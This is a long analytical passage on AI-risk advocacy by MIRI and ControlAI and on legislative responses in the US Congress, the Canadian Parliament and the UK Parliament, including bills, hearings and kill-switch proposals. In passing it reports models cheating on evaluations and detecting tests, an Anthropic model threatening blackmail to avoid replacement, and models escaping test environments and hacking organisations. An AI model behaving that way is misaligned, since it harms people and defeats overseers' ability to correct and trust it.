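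In December 2025, MIRI had little to offer a member of Congress who agreed with its call for a global halt and wanted to act immediately. It had published a complete treaty, but only a president can negotiate one. It had not yet worked out which laws Congress could pass first to monitor AI chips, or what legislation would require companies to install tamper-proof means of checking how customers use the chips. The appeal listed these as questions for the coming year and said the team needed to produce "shovel-ready packages" for concerned politicians.

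It also said a larger team could do "much, much more", and that MIRI wanted to hire people with policy experience. The fundraiser raised just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million, and secured the matching grant on offer. The communications team had still grown from five people to thirteen by March 2026, although its main work is reaching the public.

### What a charity may say to Congress

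MIRI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a tax-exempt charity whose donors can deduct their gifts. It may not support or oppose any candidate for office, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities.

Tax law defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, so the limit on it covers less than it might seem to. A charity lobbies when it tells a legislator or an aide what it thinks of a specific bill or legislative proposal, or when it urges the public to press their representatives about one. Soares is not lobbying if he tells a senator that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He can also hand over research that reaches a firm conclusion, provided it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves. Comments to federal agencies about their rules are not lobbying either.

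Congress never defined "substantial", so a charity that wants certainty can choose a test based on its spending. The lobbying allowance is 20 percent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its mission, falling in steps to 5 percent of anything above $1.5 million, up to a total of $1 million a year. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Under this test, a charity of that size could spend roughly $500,000 a year on lobbying, with up to a quarter of that going to appeals to the public. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess and can lose its tax exemption if it does so persistently.

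Under that test, a treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representatives begin to negotiate it. No negotiation on superintelligence had begun, so a charity using the test could ask every senator to back a treaty without using any of its allowance, while asking them to vote for a domestic ban would use some. The law therefore interferes least with MIRI's main demand. The limit would matter more if Congress were considering a serious bill, since MIRI would then want to campaign for a particular text.

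The institute's appeals to its own supporters fit within these rules. In June 2026, in *Announcing* (2026), a quarterly newsletter, MIRI told readers that this was "an excellent time" to contact their political representatives and ask them to voice support for an international halt, but it did not name a bill. The newsletter also pointed to an opinion article in *The Hill*, a newspaper that congressional staff read, in which MIRI called on the US government to lead in coordinating a halt.

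On this evidence, tax law only partly explains why MIRI had so little influence on Congress. A few people did most of its briefings, and several of them were also writing research, promoting a book or running an organisation.

### ControlAI's figures

ControlAI claims to have briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025 on the extinction risk from superintelligence and the need for a global prohibition. MIRI does not publish a count of its briefings. Connor Leahy leads ControlAI's work in the United States, which the group describes as strictly non-partisan. ControlAI has also helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages urging elected officials to support legislation to prohibit superintelligence.

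The first figure is hard to interpret. ControlAI also presents it as "100+ briefings", which would count meetings instead of people, so an office that took three briefings would count three times. Either way, the total mixes elected members with their aides. Congress has 535 voting members and many thousands of staff, so a hundred briefings could have reached anywhere from about a fifth of the members to almost none. The count also has no end date and cannot be broken down by month.

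Still, a hundred briefings is a serious effort for a group that had only begun this work in mid-2025, and it makes MIRI's influence harder to judge. A member who started worrying about superintelligence that winter could have heard the case from Leahy, from Soares or from neither. The two groups want much the same thing, so members' public remarks would rarely show which group had briefed them.

### The book in a hearing room

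House committees held several hearings on AI between September and January, and the book came up in at least one. MIRI (2026) reported in its March newsletter that Sherman held up a copy at a January hearing and recommended it. He said the title told the whole story and complained that the AI companies were not really focused on the problem it raised.

MIRI did not identify the hearing, but it may have been the House Foreign Affairs Committee's session of 14 January, "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party", since Sherman sits on that committee. According to the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, told members that the outcome of the race directly affected America's military position against China and that "it is that black and white". He called the race unusual because AI helps to improve other AI, so that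 "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". Mast treated this feedback as a reason to hurry, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear it because AI systems that improve their successors could soon pass beyond anyone's control.

Other hearings covered different subjects. The House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, chaired by Nancy Mace, met on 17 September, the day after the book's publication, to discuss the future of AI. In January a House Science subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about the administration's AI Action Plan. The chairman, Jay Obernolte, introduced the session as one about advancing that plan, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, attacked federal payments to Elon Musk over a system that she said gave "perverts" access to child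 pornography.

MIRI's reports from the period mention neither of these hearings, nor any MIRI witness before a committee of Congress. They do mention that a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify in late November. MIRI had good reason to publicize any testimony to Congress, so there probably was none. The same reasoning suggests that Sherman's gesture was the book's main moment in a hearing, though MIRI, which is based in Berkeley, could easily have missed a passing reference.

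### Sherman's bill

Sherman was interested in the subject long before the book came out. In a 2007 speech he said that "engineered intelligence" was a more explosive issue than even the spread of nuclear weapons, and he cited experts who had told the House Science Committee that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. When he held up the book in January, some people who had worked on AI risk for years were surprised to learn of his earlier interest. A few of them regretted that their field had mostly ruled out political work and so had never looked for him. Several groups concerned with extinction had reportedly been in touch with his office more recently, however.

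In late February, according to MIRI's March newsletter, Rep. Brad Sherman posted that "whoever leads in AI may lead this century" and asked what would happen if AI itself were in control. He said he was "pushing legislation". In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, his office presents the bill as a response to the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than to the misuse of AI as a tool.

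The bill would authorise federal grants for research and create a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency whose technical standards are mostly voluntary, to assess threats from AI. Researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and goals of their own, and look for ways to prevent those traits from arising. Congress would still have to provide the money for the grants in a separate spending law.

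Sherman's office argues that the companies will not do this work themselves because "Silicon Valley billionaires" have no financial interest in it. It says the little research the companies do on preventing harm to society concerns short-term and relatively moderate problems such as privacy. This is overstated, since leading AI companies employ teams that study how to keep advanced systems under control, and MIRI worked on little else for two decades. The argument about proportion is stronger, because the industry is spending trillions of dollars to make AI more powerful and a tiny fraction of that on control. Sherman's own figure is also small. His office says it is time to start spending "a few million", which might be less than MIRI's annual budget.

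Sherman's office states that it developed the bill "in consultation with" Soares, and it summarises the danger with the book's title. This is the strongest link between MIRI and any legislative proposal in Congress during these months, because it comes from the lawmaker's own office and names both the adviser and the book. It does not show that MIRI gave Sherman the idea, since he was already worried about this in 2007. More likely, the book's success gave him a good opportunity to act, and Soares helped him with the details.

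Soares's advice seems to have had a limited effect on the measures in the bill. The bill would fund research into controlling AI, but MIRI turned to policy partly because it had lost hope that such research would succeed in time. The bill does not limit training runs or chips, or direct anyone to negotiate with China. Sherman's office does not say what would happen if the new programme found a system that was copying itself or pursuing its own goals. NIST could publish the finding, but it has no general power to make a company switch off a model.

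The emphasis on self-awareness is also Sherman's own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system could kill everyone by competently pursuing its goals, whether or not it is conscious, so a lethal system could pass a test for self-awareness. Self-preservation and self-replication, which Sherman's office also lists, are closer to their concerns.

Sherman and MIRI differ most on the halt itself. Sherman's office recalls that Musk and others called for a six-month pause in 2023 and adds, "The pause didn't happen, nor is any future pause likely." This is a prediction rather than an argument against a pause, and MIRI also admits that governments do not yet have the will for one. But MIRI campaigns to create that will, while Sherman took its absence for granted and proposed something the current Congress might conceivably pass. A member of the minority party has reason to think that way, though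 it means accepting that companies will keep building while the grants go out.

In its newsletter, MIRI called the bill "a positive sign" that policymakers were beginning to recognise catastrophic risks, and added that it strongly believes international coordination is necessary. Soares had a reasonable case for helping with even this modest bill, since a government programme that documented AI systems resisting control would make MIRI's argument easier to accept. But members who had voted for research grants might feel they had dealt with the problem.

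Sherman's office gives no bill number, date of introduction, cosponsors or committee. If he has introduced the bill, it would naturally go to the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. In late February he was still speaking of legislation he was "pushing". Until the bill has a number and a published text, it is best counted as a public statement containing a proposal.

### Sanders in California

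The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced on 4 February, in *Sanders to Meet with AI Leaders in California*, that he would travel there to question the industry's leaders. In his statement, Sanders objected that "a handful of billionaires" were shaping the future of humanity behind closed doors while working people had no voice. VTDigger (2026), a Vermont news site, reported on 19 February that he was in California that week, mainly to discuss how AI would affect working people and the economy.

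Sanders also heard from people who want to stop the companies from reaching their main goal. According to MIRI's newsletter, Yudkowsky and Soares "joined other researchers" to brief him on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The newsletter gives no date, but the briefing appears to have been part of this trip. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, also appeared in the senator's video. Sanders released a two-minute highlight, which went viral on Twitter, and a nine-minute version. MIRI did not say whether anyone showed him the draft agreement.

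Sanders published video of his meeting with the researchers under his own name, which few of the politicians MIRI had spoken to were willing to do. By contrast, he and Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, refused to name the executives they met on the same trip. Khanna would say only that they were "senior leaders" at the most prominent technology companies.

On Friday 20 February Sanders and Khanna spoke at Stanford University. Sanders said that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of what was coming, according to Lauren Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’*, a Guardian report that his office reposted. He called it "the most dangerous moment in the modern history of this country". His examples were mostly of truck drivers and fast-food workers losing their jobs, and of people coming to depend on AI for emotional support. His remedy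 was the moratorium on new data centres that he had already proposed, which would "slow down the revolution and protect workers" while lawmakers caught up.

Gambino's report of the speech does not mention extinction, a treaty or MIRI. Sanders also said that AI and robotics were "neither good nor bad" and that the question was whether a few billionaires or the general public would benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that framing for superintelligence, because they expect it to kill its owners along with everyone else.

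Khanna did not support even the moratorium. He wanted to "steer" AI and favoured what he called a Singapore model, under which data centres would grow with more renewable energy and better use of water. San José Spotlight reported from the same event that he described himself as an "AI democratist" and neither an accelerationist nor a doomer. Both speakers at Stanford were unusually critical of the industry, but MIRI's position was still well outside the range of their discussion.

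A moratorium on data centres would partly overlap with MIRI's proposed halt, since new frontier models need ever more computing power. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centres and build new ones abroad. OpenAI had announced a very large one in the United Arab Emirates the previous July. MIRI asks for a worldwide agreement largely because companies could avoid national restrictions by moving abroad. ControlAI declines to support such moratoriums, arguing that they do not address the risk of extinction.

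Sanders had heard the extinction argument before the briefing. In an interview the previous summer, he had said that the fear of losing control of AI was "not science fiction" and that he had spoken that same day to a very knowledgeable person who held it. The briefing did put two of MIRI's leaders in front of a senator with a very large audience, and he shared what they told him.

Talking about extinction hurt Senator Bernie Sanders somewhat politically, because he speaks for organised labour and part of the left regards such talk as advertising for the AI industry's products. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quoted Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about labour and technology, as saying that Sanders's remarks on the subject were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Sanders continued anyway. On 25 March, he and Representative Alexandria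 Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, and he included "our very survival as human beings" among the things AI would affect. In April he hosted a forum on the need for international cooperation.

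## Parliamentarians in the United Kingdom and Canada, 2025–2026

Malo Bourgon of MIRI testified on 26 November 2025 to a Canadian House of Commons committee that was studying how to regulate AI. The US Congress seems never to have called a witness from MIRI. In Britain there is no public record that MIRI met or briefed any MP or peer, but by September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers wanted the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI did most of the campaigning in both Canada and Britain.

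| Event | Level of response | MIRI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian ethics committee questions Bourgon, November 2025 | Hearing | Witness |
| ControlAI briefs more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators | Contact | None on record |
| Canadian MPs and senators back ControlAI's call for a treaty | Public statement | None on record |
| Canada signs a voluntary declaration on AI safety, November 2026 | Government position | None on record |
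| More than 110 UK lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign | Public statement | None on record |
| Peers debate superintelligence, January 2026 | Public statement | None on record |
| UK human rights committee takes evidence and reports, December 2025 to September 2026 | Hearing | None on record |
| MPs and peers propose a "kill switch" in a cyber security bill, 2026 | Bill | None on record |
| Alex Sobel MP introduces a bill to ban superintelligence, September 2026 | Bill | None on record |
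| UK government declines to support that bill, September 2026 | Government position | None on record |

The Lords debates count as public statements because no committee took evidence in them.

### Bourgon's testimony in Ottawa

Bourgon appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics alongside Antoine Guilmain, a data protection lawyer. According to the transcript, *Evidence, Number 019* (2025), he told members that the race to superintelligence would by default end in loss of control, "likely resulting in human extinction". He said that developers grow AI systems through trial and error and have little insight into what happens inside them. He added that models already cheat on evaluations and increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good test results are weaker evidence than they used to be.

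He then asked Canadian politicians to say publicly that, according to top experts, the race to superintelligence was far too dangerous, and to start a global conversation about stopping it. He also suggested that the House ask the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath. Bourgon accepted that Canada could not stop the race alone. His requests were realistic for a country that would have no seat on the two-member council in MIRI's draft agreement, but they were modest, and the committee could have granted all of them without legislation.

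Bourgon's opening statement also made the halt sound milder than it is. He said the world needed to stop only "the race to AIs that exceed humans in every way", and that people could keep self-driving cars, today's chatbots and AI tools for discovering drugs. He did not mention that MIRI's draft, published that same month, would also ban most large training runs and much of the research into better training methods. MIRI would say that nothing weaker can stop the race.

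### Questions from three parties

Michael Barrett, a Conservative, came closest to MIRI's demand. He asked whether preventing the worst case required a moratorium on development until "robust and conflict-free" regulations were in place. Bourgon did not say yes, but answered that one actor slowing down would not stop others from building a dangerous system, and that the best chance was to agree with international partners on which frontiers not to push. This fits MIRI's view that a pause in one country gains little time.

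Gabriel Hardy, another Conservative, sorted opinion on AI into doomers, realists and enthusiasts, and put Bourgon among the doomers. He recalled that scientists had once said a person travelling in a car at 100 km/h would die, and he asked what was so different this time. Bourgon agreed that many warnings about new technology had been wrong. But he said that nuclear weapons had turned out to be real, and that governments treat them very differently from the internet. He thought AI was different in kind because it could automate the process of automation.

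Hardy preferred to leave the technology alone for a while, watch how people used it, and legislate if something went wrong. That approach is sensible for harms a country can notice and correct. It would fail against the danger Bourgon described, in which nobody could correct the first big mistake, so their underlying disagreement was about whether that danger exists. Michael Cooper, the other Conservative to speak, questioned only Guilmain. He asked whether the European Union's AI law was the gold standard, what burden it places on business, and whether Canada could learn from Britain's more flexible approach.

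The governing Liberals mostly asked about ordinary regulation. Abdelhaq Sari asked whether the state should regulate how companies develop AI or only how people use it. Leslie Church asked about product liability, and Bourgon told her that it could be useful but would not remove the incentive to race. He also thought governments needed to know who could train the most powerful models, and should not let developers publish models that could help somebody make an unprecedented bioweapon. When Gurbux Saini asked whether Parliament should use AI, Bourgon said "absolutely" and added that a model had helped him with his speech.

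Linda Lapointe, also a Liberal, gave Bourgon his best opening when she asked where the worldwide conversation should begin. He named the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but left the choice to experts in diplomacy. It was a thin answer, given that the organisation he heads had just published a fifteen-article treaty and a step-by-step route towards it.

Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois pressed the subject hardest. He had read MIRI's proposal for an off-switch and asked Bourgon to explain it. According to the House of Commons ethics committee, Bourgon said governments needed to build this capability now, although the political will to use it did not yet exist. He added that MIRI had recently sketched a model international agreement, but he did not describe its terms and nobody asked about them. Thériault's question is the clearest evidence that a Canadian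 legislator had studied MIRI's policy ideas before the hearing.

Thériault also asked about tests in which AI systems had resisted replacement. In one simulation, he said, a model made by Anthropic threatened to blackmail an engineer. Bourgon replied that researchers had expected this. An AI system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes to the goal, because each makes success more likely. Such behaviour still looked clumsy and had appeared in test environments, but he worried about the same behaviour in more capable systems.

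Guilmain made the strongest objection to a ban. He said he could not define superintelligence, and he doubted that legislators should put a moratorium on something they could not define when AI in employment, justice and biometrics already needed their attention. MIRI's drafters had largely avoided the same difficulty by limiting computing power, which inspectors can measure. Bourgon touched on this only in his opening statement, when he said the world could rein in the specialised chips and enormous data centres the race depends on. He answered Guilmain's point about priorities by saying that "we're allowed to have many problems at once".

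### Who prompted the Canadian study

Thériault told the committee that he had proposed the study, and the members adopted the motion for it on 17 September 2025. He said that reading the "Statement on Superintelligence" had astonished him. FLI published that statement on 22 October, so it cannot have prompted the motion. The text he described, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, is the one-sentence 2023 statement that the Center for AI Safety organised and Bourgon had just quoted. Thériault seems to have confused the two statements, neither of which MIRI organised.

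In a summary of its results, ControlAI (2026) claims that its work "led to" the hearings, and it lists Bourgon among the witnesses. The claim is plausible, since ControlAI was briefing Canadian politicians in this period and Thériault's party later endorsed its campaign. But the group was appealing to donors in the same text, its Canadian operation was probably no more than a few months old when the committee adopted the motion, and Thériault did not mention ControlAI when he explained his reasons. He quoted a newspaper at length during the hearing, and may have heard of the 2023 statement there or from ControlAI.

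Bourgon and Guilmain were the study's first witnesses, and several people who favour a ban followed them. The committee heard Connor Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour on 1 December, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. They appeared as executives of Conjecture, an AI company, although Leahy also leads ControlAI's American work. The official record, the House of Commons ethics committee's *Evidence, Number 020* (2025), includes a direct request for Canada to begin negotiating an agreement to prohibit superintelligence, which was more than Bourgon had asked for five days earlier.

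Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of FLI and David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, testified to the House of Commons ethics committee on 2 February 2026 (*Evidence, Number 025*, 2026). ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and its Canadian lead, Samuel Buteau, also appeared during the study. MIRI's witness was therefore one of many who wanted to prevent superintelligence, and any member persuaded by the end of the study had heard the case from at least three other organisations.

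### What Ottawa did afterwards

ControlAI says it has briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. Buteau, who used to work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, met 34 of them in February 2026. ControlAI has also appeared before two House committees and two Senate committees.

ControlAI's most important result in Canada is its *Campaign Statement*, which calls on the country to "negotiate an international 'trust but verify' regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". The published supporters include three Liberal MPs who have all served in cabinet (Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault), four Conservative MPs, an independent and four senators. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc's MPs. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from nuclear arms control, and the statement is closer to MIRI's plan than FLI's statement was because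 it includes both an international agreement and verification. However, it is only one sentence long and has no thresholds, limits on research or provision for force. An opposition party also risks little by signing it, since only the government can negotiate.

The ethics committee does not appear to have published a report on its study by the beginning of December 2026, so the government had no recommendation on an international agreement to accept or refuse. The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) reported that a witness told a Senate committee in April that Ottawa should treat superintelligence as a national and global threat and ban its development. The Senate's human rights committee studied AI between February and May and accepted written evidence from ControlAI. The summary of its report, the Senate of Canada's *Artificial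 Intelligence and Human Rights*, begins with jobs, entry-level work for young people, inequality and workplace surveillance.

At the end of Bourgon's hearing, the ethics committee's chairman, John Brassard, complained that the committee had contacted the AI minister, Evan Solomon, eight or nine times without arranging a date for him to appear. Solomon appeared on 5 February 2026, according to the House of Commons ethics committee's *Evidence, Number 026* (2026). Thériault had already accused him of caring less about regulating AI than about its economic benefits, and asked Bourgon whether that was naive. Bourgon said it depended on which AI the minister meant. He would welcome faster adoption in science, but thought it would be an extremely big mistake to trust companies to do whatever they wanted on the way to much more powerful systems.

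The government's programme supports Thériault's view. In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a national strategy, "AI for All". Its targets include an extra $200 billion in economic growth and a rise in business adoption of AI from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, according to Open Canada's *The Human Dimension of Canada’s AI Strategy*. Carney also announced a $1.6 billion federal investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models.

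Internationally, Canada has supported oversight of AI but not prohibition. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that it was among 20 countries that called for stronger oversight during the UN General Assembly in September. In November it signed a non-binding declaration led by France, under which governments and AI companies would share information about risks and set up early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the declaration. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

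The declaration overlaps a little with MIRI's plan, because notifying other governments of incidents would be an early step in any serious agreement. But it assumes that companies will keep building more powerful systems, which MIRI wants them to stop doing. Meanwhile, Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*, reported on 1 December that members of several parties were interested in a permanent committee on AI.

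### A British campaign without MIRI

MIRI aimed its briefings mainly at the US federal government. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI approached lawmakers without waiting for MIRI, and began by writing to every member of both houses of Parliament without an introduction. It reports that about half of the lawmakers it briefs support its campaign, and that more than 110 had done so in little more than a year. They are fewer than a tenth of all MPs and peers, but ControlAI had fewer than fifteen staff, and by its account many of the lawmakers had never heard of the risk from superintelligence before the meeting.

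ControlAI describes the 110 supporters as "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat". A lawmaker can recognise that threat and still prefer safety tests or better funding for researchers to a ban, so the 110 may not all support one. The Canadian statement commits its signatories to more, because it explicitly calls for an international prohibition.

ControlAI's plan for reaching a treaty also differs from MIRI's. ControlAI hopes to assemble a coalition of countries, including middle powers such as Britain and Canada, that would treat the development of superintelligence as a severe threat to their security and use inspections and sanctions against it. MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China and gives other countries much less say. British backbenchers can act on ControlAI's plan now. But a coalition without either superpower could not inspect most of the world's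 leading AI developers, so both plans ultimately depend on American and Chinese consent.

ControlAI also says its work led to two debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords. In an exchange on 26 January 2026, which Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reproduces, a member reminded the minister that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had described a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The member urged ministers to begin talks with other countries about safety controls. These warnings came from serving officials, whose counterparts in Washington had been much quieter, but neither warning amounts to support for a halt.

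Three days later the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones attacked the government's approach of regulating how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator," he said, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). He added that the AI Security Institute could only advise, and that ministers had promised binding regulation in July 2024 but had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft law. His argument gives a good reason to intervene before a superintelligence exists, but it does not settle how early. A government could accept it and still conclude that present systems need only rules on use.

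### From a "kill switch" to a ban

Some supporters then tried to change the law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and rehearse for emergencies, but they could challenge an order in the High Court. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported the amendment, from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Desmond Swayne. The government did not endorse it. Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords in September, and TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that he saw it as a last resort.

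MIRI's "off-switch" has a different purpose from Sobel's amendment. The amendment would stop a particular system in Britain during an emergency, whereas MIRI wants governments to be able to halt frontier development worldwide before an emergency occurs. MIRI would doubt that cutting the power to a building could stop a superintelligence in time. The amendment's wording also suggests that it did not come from MIRI. By ControlAI's account, it defines superintelligent AI by three abilities: compromising national security without human direction, escaping oversight and upsetting international stability. ControlAI's Canadian statement uses the same definition, word for word.

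In early September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Its definition of superintelligence covers AI systems that could seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating such systems, and would provide for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources that could contribute to one. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide treaty, according to Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. Sobel claimed that it was the first bill in any G7 parliament to ban superintelligence.

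In substance, this is the closest British legislators have come to MIRI's position. The bill combines a domestic ban with a duty to pursue an international one, and Miotti justifies that duty as MIRI does, on the grounds that a national law cannot stop somebody from building superintelligence in another country. The largest difference is in how a government would know when to act. MIRI's draft uses compute thresholds, while Sobel's bill uses a system's capabilities and leaves the control of precursors largely to ministers, so a reluctant government could do very little under it.

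Events probably helped the bill more than any campaigner did. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that some of its models had compromised three organisations during tests. ControlAI already had its supporters and some of its wording ready before either disclosure. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, Stuart Russell told a small audience in Westminster, including some MPs, that there was a serious chance of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

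More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Darren Jones, a Labour MP, wrote separately to Burnham and the OECD, calling for the United Nations to intervene in what he called the "unsafe development of super intelligence". He argued that governments had to step in whether or not the companies' warnings were genuine.

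### The British government's position

Burnham's government replied that the bill was not the right approach, though it was exploring unspecified future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of a report in *The Guardian*. Sobel is not a minister, so his was a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law without government help. Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further. The article reported that ministers had also rejected a kill switch, and that there was still no sign of the comprehensive AI law that Labour had promised under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer.

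Meanwhile, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both houses and several parties, had asked for such a law. In December 2025 it questioned the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy about what superintelligence would mean for humanity, and in February 2026 it took evidence from the AI minister and executives of Meta and Microsoft. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that members raised existential risk alongside misinformation and child safety, and that the executives favoured more uniform rules across the world. Companies may want this for commercial reasons, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than many.

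The committee published its report on 14 September, the week after Sobel's bill. It concluded that British law was not fit for purpose because it applies to AI mainly when someone uses a system, and because regulators cannot test a system before release or block it. It asked for an AI bill that would place heavier duties on riskier systems, and for an independent body to oversee AI. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the practices the committee wanted the bill to prohibit. Most are uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation, but the list also includes developing very powerful systems such as AGI and ASI. The committee left the details of the prohibitions to a public consultation.

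Taken literally, a ban that covered AGI would begin earlier than Sobel's, which would apply only once a system could overpower the authorities. The committee came to it through concerns about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, which is unusual for this subject, and its main recommendation would be worth carrying out even if superintelligence never arrived. That makes it easier for a government to adopt than a treaty, but also easier to adopt without the part about AGI. Ministers have so far adopted none of it. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline for a government response passed without any commitments, and the charity has joined other organisations in a letter of protest to the prime minister.

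## Sanders calls for a treaty at the Capitol, March to June 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders argued for an international treaty on AI at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026, about two months after Yudkowsky and Soares briefed him. Many other members of Congress voiced fears about AI that spring, and at least one asked whether it might destroy the country. Most of them wanted an American lead over China or better American defences.

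### Fears at a House roundtable

Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee met jointly on 16 April to discuss "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican and former software engineer, opened the meeting. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026), he wanted to talk about how America "can and must win" the competition with China, and he argued that government red tape only slowed American companies down. He called the event an "informal discussion", so it was not a hearing, and the members' remarks are better treated as public statements. Most of the seven guests came from business or universities. Mark Beall, who had raised the idea of a treaty in written testimony the previous June, also attended, but nobody from MIRI did.

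Some members were gloomy about AI. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, said that AI was here to stay, then asked whether any guest believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that the Office of Rep. Dave Min reposted. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits, and imagined "the house is on fire" ten years later. Many members were also worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it was so good at hacking.

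John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared a different loss of control, in which an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. MIRI would recognise part of this problem, since commanders would no longer control the weapon. But McGuire's concern would lead a government to build more obedient systems, and MIRI thinks nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

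Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, answered Crane's question: "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because people needed to know much more about how the models work. His economic case also appears in ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026). If AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year, the American economy would be 22 percent larger by 2045 and annual deficits would be $640 billion smaller. A halt could put some of those gains at risk, although MIRI's draft would let people keep using today's models and building specialised ones.

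Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security. No published account reports that he repeated his suggestion of a treaty or that any member proposed international limits. Govly's *Artificial Intelligence and American Power* (2026), an unsigned summary, lists the main policy requests as national standards, investment in safety research and workers, and a federal law to override state AI laws.

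### The panel of 29 April

Sanders called his event "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". It lasted about 75 minutes and was broadcast live from the Capitol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that the audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists. No committee took part, so this too was a public statement, though one made by a serving senator.

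Sanders's American speaker was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of FLI. David Krueger, the machine learning researcher at the Université de Montréal who had testified in Ottawa in February, also attended in person. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video at 7 a.m. China time. Xue chairs the expert committee that advises on AI governance in China, and Zeng is a member.

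No MIRI speaker sat on the panel. The panel's clearest link to a campaign was to FLI. Zeng said that he, Xue and Tegmark had together supported "the superintelligence statement", apparently meaning FLI's statement of October 2025. Sanders introduced Krueger as the person who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction.

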